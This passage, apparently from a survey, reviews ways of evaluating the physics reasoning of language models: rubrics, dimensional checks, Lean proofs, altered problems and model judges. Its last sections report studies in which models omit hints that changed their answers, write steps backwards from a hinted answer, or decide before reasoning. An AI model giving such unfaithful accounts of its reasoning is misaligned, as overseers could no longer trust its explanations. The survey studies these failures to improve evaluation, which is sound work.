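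Other physics benchmarks count steps without a graph. *PhysReason* scores both the steps and the answer on 1,200 problems, which average 8.1 steps overall and 15.6 for the hard ones. The best models of early 2025 got less than 60% of the answers right. The step scores pointed to weaknesses in applying theorems, understanding the physical process, calculating, and analysing the conditions. *OmniPhys* (2026) divides the standard solution into m key steps and gives a process score of n/m, separate from the score for the result.

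Physics problems often have several valid solutions, so in PhysElite, Xu and colleagues score each step of the model's own derivation 1, 0.5 or 0, even if the reference solution takes a different route. The vorticity solution would get full marks. However, the score then depends on which steps the model writes. If the process score is an average, a model could raise it by adding easy, true statements around one bad step. Lengthening a derivation with one false step from three steps to ten would raise its score from 67% to 90%.

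### Partial credit for a nearly correct formula

Some benchmarks give partial credit by measuring how far the final formula is from the reference, without scoring the derivation. PHYBench introduced this method, and Wang, Huang and colleagues adapted it for CMPhysBench.

A program first turns each formula into a tree, with a node for every number, symbol and operation. It then counts the smallest number of edits that would turn the model's tree into the reference tree. A formula that needs no edits gets 100. Otherwise the score is

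60 − 100 × edits / nodes in the reference tree

with a minimum of zero. In the example that Wang, Huang and colleagues give, the reference equation has 13 nodes. A response that needs one edit gets 60 − 100/13, or about 52, and a response that needs nine gets 0. Strict marking would give both of them nothing. PHYBench's original measure gave both wrong equations 100, which is one reason they extended it to handle equations properly.

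The number of edits doesn't always match the seriousness of the mistake. The height of a ball thrown straight up at speed v is vt − ½gt². If each number, symbol and operation counts as one node, the tree for this formula has ten nodes. Changing the minus to a plus takes one edit, so a formula in which gravity pushes the ball upwards scores 50. The formula vt, which leaves out gravity, is about seven edits away and scores 0, even though its error is always half that of the formula with the plus sign.

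The score changed the 18 models' results more than their ranking. Grok 4 had the best average, 36.0, compared with a strict accuracy of 28.9%. Grok 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both measures, and the broad groups of models below them stayed in the same order. Wang, Huang and colleagues say that the score credits near misses such as slips in units or constants. A correct formula still gets 100 however the model found it, so the score, like ordinary final-answer scoring, cannot detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

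### Points from an expert's rubric

Examiners usually give partial credit with a rubric, a list of things that earn points. A teacher might mark the sliding block out of ten, with 2 points for stating that energy is conserved, 3 for the height, 3 for the energy and 2 for the speed. The model that used the cosine might get the 2 points for stating the principle correctly. If the teacher also gives credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, it gets 7. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to decide whether those later steps earn credit, which isn't necessary when marking only identifies the first error.

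*FrontierScience* (2026) uses rubrics to score research tasks that have no single short answer. According to OpenAI, which built the benchmark, the published questions consist of 100 olympiad-style problems with short answers and 60 original research tasks of the kind a PhD scientist might face. Each research task has a ten-point rubric, with the points divided among items that a grader can judge objectively. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the first evaluation, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks.

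The 52-point difference doesn't show how rubric marking affects scores, because the two sets contain different problems. Measuring that would require marking the same solutions both by rubric and by final answer. But the rubric clearly makes it possible to test work that final-answer scoring can't handle.

Rubrics for such work take a lot of expert time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that 45 scientists wrote the research tasks, each expected to take at least three to five hours to solve. Solving all 60 once would take at least 180 to 300 hours, not counting the time needed to write and review the rubrics. GPT-5 helps apply the rubrics, which saves time on every later test.

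A rubric can also penalize an unexpected method. The item "Finds a height of 2.5 m" gives no marks to the solver who used acceleration. Rewording it as "reaches the speed by a valid argument" would credit that solver but leave more to the grader's judgement. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) instructs its judge, which gives marks from 1 to 5, to reward sound reasoning even if it differs from the reference.

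*TriPhysBench* (2026) uses a judge that compares the model's solution with the reference but is not given the question. Such a judge can check whether an unfamiliar method is consistent, but it may not be able to determine whether the method fits the problem.

*PhysScope* (2026) fixes its rubric before any answers are examined, so the rubric can't be adjusted to favour a particular model. Because a fixed rubric can't anticipate every valid method, an independent audit also covers 10% of the samples, and human reviewers settle all disputes over the score or the reference.

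Some rubrics reward the appearance of careful work. The one in *PhysicsSolutionAgent* (2026) scores equations from 0 to 5, and its description of the top mark includes formatting in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. A correct derivation in plain text would not meet that description, although typesetting only makes equations easier to read and does not affect whether they are true.

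### Scoring the logic

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, try to score the logic of a physics derivation directly. Their benchmark, PhysLogic, has 864 problems taken from research papers in nine fields of physics. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the problems and solutions and listed the key steps of each, with a weight for its importance. A program then compares the meaning of the model's sentences with the key steps and calculates three scores:

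- Logical fidelity depends on how many key steps the derivation covers, and how many of its sentences correspond to one.
- Causal connection is the weighted share of pairs of key steps that appear in the right order.
- Inferential progress is high if each sentence adds something new and low if the model keeps returning to the same ideas.

Suppose a problem has four equally important key steps and a model writes ten sentences. Three of them match a key step, each with a similarity of 0.8. The coverage of key steps is 3 × 0.8/4 = 0.6, and the share of matching sentences is 3/10 = 0.3. Logical fidelity is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4. If the model made the same three points in five sentences, logical fidelity would be 0.6. If it got one of the six pairs of key steps in the wrong order, its score for causal connection would be 5/6.

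These scores capture more of an argument's structure than a count of milestones does, but similarity of meaning is a poor test of truth. "The block drops by 5 × cos 30°" is nearly the same sentence as "The block drops by 5 × sin 30°", so a program that compares sentences this way could easily match the false step to the right one. The steps would also be in the correct order, and each sentence would add something new.

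*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the form of an argument without using a reference. A small model labels the roles in each sentence, such as a claim, evidence or an expression of doubt. A program then checks whether the roles within each sentence form an accepted combination and whether they follow each other in a sensible order. The first check makes up 70% of the score. Neither check tests whether the statements are true.

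This needs no reference solution and doesn't tie the solver to a particular method. But the first part gives full marks to a plain claim and half marks to a hedged one, so "The speed is 9.2 m/s" would score higher than "The speed is probably 7 m/s", even though only the second is right.

Kim and Yang tested seven models on 39 sets of questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE score and accuracy. Some of that correlation could arise because both tend to be lower on harder questions. Within a single subject, models with similar TRACE scores can differ widely in accuracy. On college physics questions from MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 had a TRACE score of 0.626 and Qwen Turbo 0.628, but DeepSeek-R1 got every answer right and Qwen Turbo got 79% right. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.581 and solved 92% of the problems, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.582 and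 solved only 32%.

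## Checks by computation, formal proof and altered problems

Several other methods test a model's reasoning without judging its prose. A program can check the dimensions of each equation or every line of a formal proof. A benchmark can also change a problem, or make it impossible to solve, and record how the model responds.

### Checking the dimensions of an equation

A quantity's dimensions are its exponents of mass, length, time and a few other base quantities. A speed is a length divided by a time, so its exponents of mass, length and time are (0, 1, −1). An acceleration has the exponents (0, 1, −2), a force (1, 1, −2) and an energy (1, 2, −2).

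Multiplying two quantities adds the exponents of their units, and taking a quantity's square root halves its exponents. Two quantities can be equal only if all their exponents match, so a program can test an equation by comparing a few numbers, as Allen explains in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026).

A block that slides down a frictionless slope and drops by h = 2.5 m reaches a final speed of v = √(2gh), or 7 m/s. If a model omits the square root, it writes v = 2gh = 49 m/s. The exponents of mass, length and time for the product gh are (0, 1, −2) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 2, −2), but those for a speed are (0, 1, −1), so a program that checks dimensions rejects the equation.

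A program can check a solution's units without a reference answer, so the check also works on problems that nobody has solved. Su and colleagues' audit includes this check for solutions that state their units. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) checks the units in every step. The model writes its steps in a fixed format, and a program repeats each calculation and compares the value and the unit with the model's. The paper warns that a step can pass and still be scientifically wrong.

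### Errors with the right dimensions

A dimensional check can't determine the numerical factor in a formula, such as the one for the period of a pendulum. If the period is proportional to LᵃgᵇMᶜ, where L is the length, g the acceleration due to gravity and M the mass, then the dimensions on both sides must match. The period has no dimension of mass, so c = 0. It has no dimension of length either, so a + b = 0. The exponent of time is 1 in the period and −2 in g, so −2b = 1. Therefore a = ½ and b = −½, and the period is √(L/g) multiplied by some number.

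A dimensional check can't confirm the 2π in the small-swing formula for a pendulum's period, T = 2π√(L/g). *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) gives constants such as π a "null dimension", with every exponent zero, so the equation passes even if a solver forgets the 2π and gets 0.32 seconds for a one-metre pendulum instead of 2.01. Angles have no dimensions either, so the check would also pass the formula for a 60° swing, where it is inaccurate.

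Different quantities can share the same exponents. If a mechanic pushes with a force of 100 N on the end of a 0.3 m spanner, the torque is 30 newton-metres. Turning the spanner through a full circle takes 2π × 30 = 188 J of energy. Torque and energy both have the exponents (1, 2, −2), so a model that gave the energy as 30 J would pass a check that only compares exponents. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* treats joules as interchangeable with kg·m²/s², so it would presumably accept this mistake.

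Checking only dimensions also misses errors of scale. Investigators traced the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to software that reported the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds instead of the specified newton-seconds. Both units have the same dimensional exponents, (1, 1, −1), but a pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds. Allen also mentions a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which makes the result a trillion times too small.

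A program can catch some of these errors if it tracks units. Under Allen's rules, adding metres to feet is an error unless the programmer explicitly converts one of them. Allen also tests whether a table of conversions contradicts itself. If a table gives a yard as 3 feet and a foot as 0.3048 metres, a yard must be 0.9144 metres, so the test rejects the table if it also gives a yard as 0.9 metres.

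*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) checks a summary against its source by comparing the dimensions and the sizes of quantities separately. A similar comparison between a solution and its problem would catch a model that changed 101.3 kPa to 101.3 Pa, even if a second error cancelled the first.

Formulas for the wrong physical regime are harder to catch. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) uses the drag on a sphere as an example. The drag depends on the sphere's diameter D, its speed v, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the fluid. These five quantities involve three base dimensions, which leaves two independent dimensionless combinations. The drag must therefore equal ρv²D² multiplied by some function of ρvD/μ, but dimensional analysis can't determine which function.

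The drag on a sphere in very slow flow is 3πμDv, which has the units of force. A model that uses this formula for a table-tennis ball moving through air at 10 m/s gets about 0.00007 N. The real drag is about 0.03 N, hundreds of times larger.

Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that models also test their work against conservation laws and limiting cases. In the black-body problem, the ratio of the energy at 450 nm to that at 700 nm should approach (700/450)⁴, or about 5.9, as the source gets very hot. Without the two "−1" terms in Planck's law, it approaches (700/450)⁵, or about 9.1. A limit test would therefore reveal this error, which doesn't affect the dimensions, if whoever writes the test knows the correct limit.

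### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, verifies that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, give a short example. They define a particle by its mass, its velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and they define kinetic energy as ½mv². They then prove that kinetic energy is never negative:

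1. Replace "kinetic energy" with ½mv².
2. Recall the assumption that m is positive.
3. Conclude that ½mv² can't be negative, because ½ and m are positive and v² is at least zero.

Without the assumption about mass, the third step would fail. A proof in Lean must therefore include conditions that people often leave out. Lean would expose many of the unchecked operations that Mang and colleagues found, because it requires a proof that x isn't zero before x can be cancelled from both sides of an equation.

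Physicists have used proof assistants such as Lean for more than a decade and have found errors in published work. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of a model with two kinds of Higgs field. Tooby-Smith formalised it and found that the condition was insufficient in a marginal case. In quantum information theory, after researchers found a gap in the original proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, others formalised a corrected proof and identified further small imprecisions.

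*Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) began the work in chemistry with derivations in thermodynamics and related fields. *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025) covers the Lennard-Jones energy, a standard approximation for the attraction and repulsion between two atoms. *LeanBET* (2026) verifies calculations of a material's surface area. *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) applies the approach to electronics and cites earlier work on chemical reactors.

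These results are still scattered. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had 289,120 theorems in September 2026. Physlib, its counterpart for physics, is much smaller, so anyone who formalises a physics calculation may first have to define the concepts it uses. *Lean4Physics* (2025), which tests models on college-level problems in Lean, started by defining a system of seven base units.

Krippendorf and colleagues note that a step that takes one line on paper could take a person a day to write in Lean. AI has made this much quicker, since a model can keep trying until Lean accepts its proof.

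### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose a model must find the period of a pendulum released at 60°. It could prove in Lean that any motion obeying the equation θ″ = −(g/L)θ repeats after 2π√(L/g), where θ is the angle and θ″ its acceleration. The theorem is true and Lean would accept the proof, but a real pendulum obeys θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, which gives a noticeably longer period at 60°.

If the model had started from the equation with the sine, it could not have proved that the period is 2π√(L/g), but at best that the period is within a certain margin of this value for angles up to a certain size. The applicability check would then be part of the theorem. Krippendorf and colleagues argue that physicists do not habitually write such conditions down, and that formal proof would require them to. This works only if the proof starts from an equation that covers the case.

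They separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended argument, and whether its assumptions suit the physical system. Lean checks only the first. Abram (2026) similarly warns in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that an AI system could excel at finding formal proofs and still choose the wrong physical model or regime.

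Krippendorf and colleagues also describe theorems whose names sound like physical laws but whose proofs only expand a definition that already contains the law. They recommend guarding against bad definitions by proving that a definition gives the right results in known special cases and limits.

Some claims in physics can't yet be checked in a proof assistant. *DualityCert* (2026) deals with Seiberg duality, the claim that two different quantum theories describe the same physics at low energies. The paper reports no known formalisation of this claim in any proof assistant. Its checker instead applies the consistency tests that originally persuaded physicists of the duality, though passing them is weaker evidence than a proof.

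### OpenAI's October papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

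According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Their withdrawal is therefore no evidence against formal proof. If anything, it supports using formal proof, since a wrong sign is the kind of error Lean would normally catch.

But a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main result. Xena counts 290 results with code, and for about 38 of them (one in eight), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything.

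A formal statement can also differ subtly from the intended one. In Xena's example, the formal statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and Lean would accept no proof. A statement that was accidentally too weak would be more dangerous, because a model could prove it.

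Checking the statement therefore takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject. Compiling the code can also be a problem. The blog's author ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. As of November, nobody had systematically done these tests on the October papers, although the author had no reason to expect any to fail.

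Even a complete formal proof may not match the derivation the model wrote in words. A model could write a faulty argument and attach a valid Lean proof that reaches the same result by different steps. Someone who needs only the result can rely on it, but a student who reads the faulty argument would learn something false.

### Changing the numbers

A simpler way to test a model's reasoning is to change the problem. A model that memorized the answer to the original will usually fail when the numbers are different.

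In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 primary-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on these versions, on average, than on the originals. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

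*MATH-Perturb* (2025) changed 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. After the simple changes, the original solution method still worked. The hard changes were also small, but they made that method fail. On the hard versions, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. These are old models, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

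*ATMOSSCI-BENCH* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies templates to atmospheric science. Experts turned course questions into 67 templates, set a realistic range for each variable, and added rules such as requiring one value to be smaller than another. They also checked the programs that calculate the answers. Ten versions of each template make 670 multiple-choice questions, and a larger set has 30 versions of each. Li and colleagues report that small changes in the values can noticeably affect the accuracy of even advanced reasoning models, and suggest that these models may be matching patterns instead of reasoning.

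Random slips are another possible explanation. A model that slips on one version in ten will get all ten versions of a problem right only 35% of the time, even if its method is perfect. Random slips should, however, be spread evenly over the templates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 98.8% of the EngTrace problems correctly, so evenly spread errors would have given it a perfect record on about 83% of the templates. It had a perfect record on 90%, so its errors were concentrated in certain templates.

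*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) requires the model to write its answer as a Python function, which a program then runs on many inputs from across the physically meaningful range. The checking itself failed on only 91 of 140,058 attempts. The test shows that the formula is right but not that the model derived it, because a correct formula recalled from memory would also pass.

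### Changing the regime or the question

Changing a problem's numbers exposes a faulty method only if the method then gives a wrong answer. The table applies this to four faults from earlier examples, assuming that the grader accepts answers within 5%.

| Fault behind a correct answer | Changes that leave it hidden | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Planck's law without its "−1" terms | Any temperature up to about 7,000 K | A source at 30,000 K |
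| The small-angle formula for a pendulum released at 40° | Any length, or any angle up to about 51° | An angle of 60° |
| Two unit slips that cancel in the gas law | Any pressure, volume or temperature | Asking for the force on a piston |
| The electron's mass in place of the reduced mass | Replacing hydrogen with deuterium | Replacing hydrogen with positronium |

A template whose pendulum angles stop at 30° would never expose the second fault, however many versions it generated, so whoever sets the ranges has to know where the usual formula breaks down. For the gas law, changing the numbers is never enough, and the examiner has to ask a different question.

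Ran and colleagues designed their matched problems to cross such boundaries. Leading models score almost perfectly on a related set, which is good evidence that they don't simply apply the most familiar formula, at least when they can reason at length. The scores are weaker evidence about regimes that textbooks rarely discuss, because a model may have learned the well-known exceptions along with the rules.

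Abram suggests changing the conditions of a known problem in unusual ways, so that looking up the standard solution no longer helps. He also proposes planting errors in published papers and asking a system to find them. A program that checks the algebra can detect a flipped sign, so he recommends errors that are consistent with the rest of the algebra but physically wrong, such as a formula used outside the range where it holds.

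### Problems that can't be solved

A benchmark can also remove necessary information from a problem or include contradictory data, so that the right response is to say the problem can't be solved. Ordinary final-answer scoring favours guessing instead, because an abstention earns no points and a guess might earn one.

*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) tests this with data from imaginary research projects. A small language model generates each project, with its variables and how they depend on each other, and a program fills folders with matching data files. The program that generates the questions has access to the rules behind the data, so it can determine which questions have an answer.

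One question asks for the median amount of glucose left after fermentation in runs with a certain date, acidity and temperature, using only rows where biomass falls within a given range. If no rows meet these conditions, there is no median. Other questions are unanswerable because the data lack a variable or because a term is ambiguous.

Bentham and Srikumar gave five models 500 questions of both kinds, along with tools for inspecting the files. GPT-5.4 did best, with 49.2% correct overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 43.7%. Three smaller models scored between 24% and 30%. The paper gives margins of error of 0.2 points, but the margin should be about four points for a sample of 500 questions, so the gap between the top two is less certain than the reported margins suggest.

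Many of the models gave confident answers when the data were insufficient. These answers reveal more about the models' reasoning than ordinary wrong answers do. If a model reports a median for a set with no rows, it can't have calculated that number from the right data.

A correct abstention is weaker evidence. Suppose a model misreads a folder name, finds no matching files and replies that the question can't be answered. If the question is unanswerable for some other reason, the model gets full credit even though its reasoning was wrong. A model that rejected every question would also get all the unanswerable ones right.

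Matched pairs deal with the second problem, because a model that rejects everything fails the valid version of each pair. Yang and Wang used such pairs in their mechanics tests. A grader could deal with the first problem by requiring the model to name the missing or contradictory premise. The benchmark's makers know which premise they changed, so they could mark this part against a key as well.

Some SciBench problems are unsolvable because they accidentally leave out necessary data. A model that matches the answer key on one of them must have memorized the answer or supplied the missing data itself.

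## What reading a derivation can and cannot show

Most scientific solutions are written in prose and equations without a formal proof, so a person or a model still has to read them to evaluate them. Both misjudge derivations. Even a flawless judge could assess only what the model being tested wrote, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.

### Giving the judge the answer

Benchmarks that use a language model as judge often give it the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this using the 237 HLE physics solutions they had already checked for errors. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but a false step in the working.

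Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, read the solutions and reported whether each contained an error and, if so, where the first one appeared. Each model did this once without the reference answer and once with it, labelled "known correct". The second prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the eight judges, and "about" marks figures calculated from the paper's other averages.

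| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Flawed solutions flagged, answer wrong | about 65% | about 95% |
| Flawed solutions flagged, answer correct | about 52% | about 44% |
| Sound solutions flagged by mistake | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| First false step named exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |

The judges' apparent improvement with the reference answer came only from solutions with a wrong answer, where their error detection rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. In solutions that contained an error but had a correct answer, the rate fell by 8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0). The reference answer may have made the judges worse at finding these errors or made no difference, but there is no evidence that it helped.

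A judge can tell that a solution with a wrong answer contains an error just by comparing its answer with the reference. A program that did only this would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on these solutions, well above the judges' average, but would miss all 24 errors in solutions with correct answers.

Giving judges the answer also hides how much they differ. With it, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. Without it, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was 52.8%, barely better than guessing, while Fable 5's was 84.4%.

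Only two of the 24 hidden errors undermined the argument for the answer. The judges did better on those two, flagging them in 14 of 16 readings without the answer and 9 of 16 with it. Two solutions are too few to support a general conclusion, but errors like these are the most important ones for a benchmark's judges to catch.

### Certifying the wrong answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from the others in ways that affect the judges. Yeadon and colleagues therefore also tested seven of the eight judges by keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer they told the judge was correct. For the sliding-block solution that used the cosine, for example, they would tell the judge that the correct answer was the solution's own 9.2 m/s instead of 7 m/s, the actual correct answer.

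Giving the judges a false answer reduced flagging on 82 flawed solutions by 65.9 points compared with giving them the true answer, and by 38.9 points compared with giving them no answer.

The judges even passed solutions in which they had previously found the error. In 177 cases, a judge without the answer had named the exact first false step. The judges passed 98 of these solutions when given the solution's own wrong answer, but only two when given the true answer.

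The researchers then took 50 sound solutions and told the judge that the correct answer was a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. The rate of flagging rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the judge marked a step in the middle of the derivation as wrong, although the reviewers had found no error there. A specific criticism from a judge is therefore not proof of a real error.

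Stronger judges also flagged far fewer flawed solutions when they were given the false answer. Fable 5 flagged 19.2% with the false answer and 83.3% with no answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 26.8% and 84.1%.

A judge can reasonably give some weight to whether a solution's final answer matches a trusted one, since errors occurred in 45% of all the solutions but only 16% of those with correct answers. But a benchmark has already checked the answer. If the judge's verdict on the derivation depends largely on the same comparison, the derivation score adds little to the answer score.

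Reference answers can also be wrong by accident, as in HLE. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing judges without the reference answer and reporting separately how often they find errors in derivations that reach correct answers. Ren and colleagues' panel for detecting shortcuts avoids this problem because it is not given the reference answer.

### Naming the faulty step

Judges were worse at locating errors than at detecting them. They missed 38.3% of the flawed solutions without the reference answer and 16.5% with it. But the share in which they named a step after the first real error rose from 20.9% without the reference answer to 34.7% with it. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the experiment can't confirm this.

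The order in which judges saw the information made some difference. When they gave a verdict first and then saw the reference answer, they named the exact step in 41.8% of the flawed solutions, the best result in the study. The rate was only 19.6% when they read one step at a time, without seeing later steps or the reference answer.

People also find it hard to locate the first error in a derivation. In a pilot study, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the derivation contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step went wrong first. In the main study, when the physicists and the AI reviewers both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

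Uncertain labels may therefore explain some of the judges' apparent failures. On 19 solutions where both reviews and the final label agreed on the step, the judges named it 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with it, though these were probably also the clearest errors. A benchmark that gives credit for every step before the first error would have the same uncertainty, because the score depends on which step the annotator chose.

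### Marking by models and by people

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in ordinary marking. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The models marked with no solution, with the official solution, and with a false solution containing an error such as a changed sign or a number ten times too large.

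The average of the five models' marks differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the official one and 31.6% with the false one. The human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 5.1%. Even with the false solution, the models kept the answers in roughly the right order. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.77, compared with 0.85 without a solution. A false solution may therefore distort individual marks more than the ranking.

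Most of these questions were worth only one or two marks. When the models marked answers to 771 university exam questions without any solutions, their average mark was off by 21.6%. The university questions typically carried three to six marks. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), which tested models on handwritten solutions, found that the models' errors varied most in electromagnetism, where missing or incorrect intermediate steps make it unclear how many marks to give.

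How much human markers agree also depends on the task. All three markers gave the same mark to 76.7% of the school and textbook answers. But when five people marked short physics essays, the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.05, so a model could hardly agree with all of them.

The results look better for derivations. Xu and colleagues compared the three judges they use for PhysElite with human experts on 800 responses. Pairs of judges agreed on 81% to 87% of the scores, and two experts agreed on 95%. But these judges evaluate each step against both the problem and the reference answer. Good overall agreement doesn't show that they can find errors in derivations that reach correct answers.

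*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses judges to score proposed laws. Five experts relabelled a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing the original verdicts, and the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark of science olympiad problems, calibrates its judge against marking by gold medallists. The medallists' comments suggest that even fluent solutions lose marks if they omit the explicit, checkable claims the rubric requires.

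*Solver to System* (2026) tests reasons more directly. Models had to decide whether scientific simulation code was valid, and when they correctly rejected faulty code, a judge examined their reasons. An expert audited 20 of these explanations. In the ten by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge found incorrect claims in six and the expert in four. Even by the expert's count, several correct verdicts came with false reasons, though the sample is tiny.

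Human readers are still needed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tests judges without a rubric or reference solution, since neither exists for new mathematics, but it still relies on human labels to determine which judges are right.

But long solutions tire people out. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users looked for errors in a model's reasoning. Many complained that such reasoning was too long, repetitive and poorly structured, and four said they couldn't trace its premises to its conclusions. The researchers then built a tool that flags possible errors and draws the links between steps, but leaves the final decision to the user.

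### Influences that the text leaves out

The other limit is that a derivation can look convincing without being faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies every important cause of the model's answer and correctly describes how those causes led to it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for a new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasons for their choice without mentioning the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

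In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions from MMLU and GPQA, then checked whether models acknowledged the hints that had influenced them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

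Benchmarks can also contain hints by accident, such as the powers of ten in SciBench's unit field.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the Anthropic test to 12 open models, most of them newer, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each hint favoured a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor believed it. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

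These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate to 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

The text a grader reads also matters. Many models produce long reasoning and then a separate answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, these models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A benchmark that reads only the final write-up may therefore miss an influence that the model discussed in its reasoning.

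Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that an explanation omitting a hint may be incomplete without being false. The small models they tested left the hint out of their explanations in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. But in many settings, replacing these explanations with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers.

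They also let the models try repeatedly. Within 16 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in a data tag or a visual mark. The objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as a false account, but it helps a grader less, because a grader usually reads only one solution and would not learn about the hint from the other 15.

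### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that has little effect on it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. They also trained a small program to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity, and had another model try to identify that answer from the reasoning written so far.

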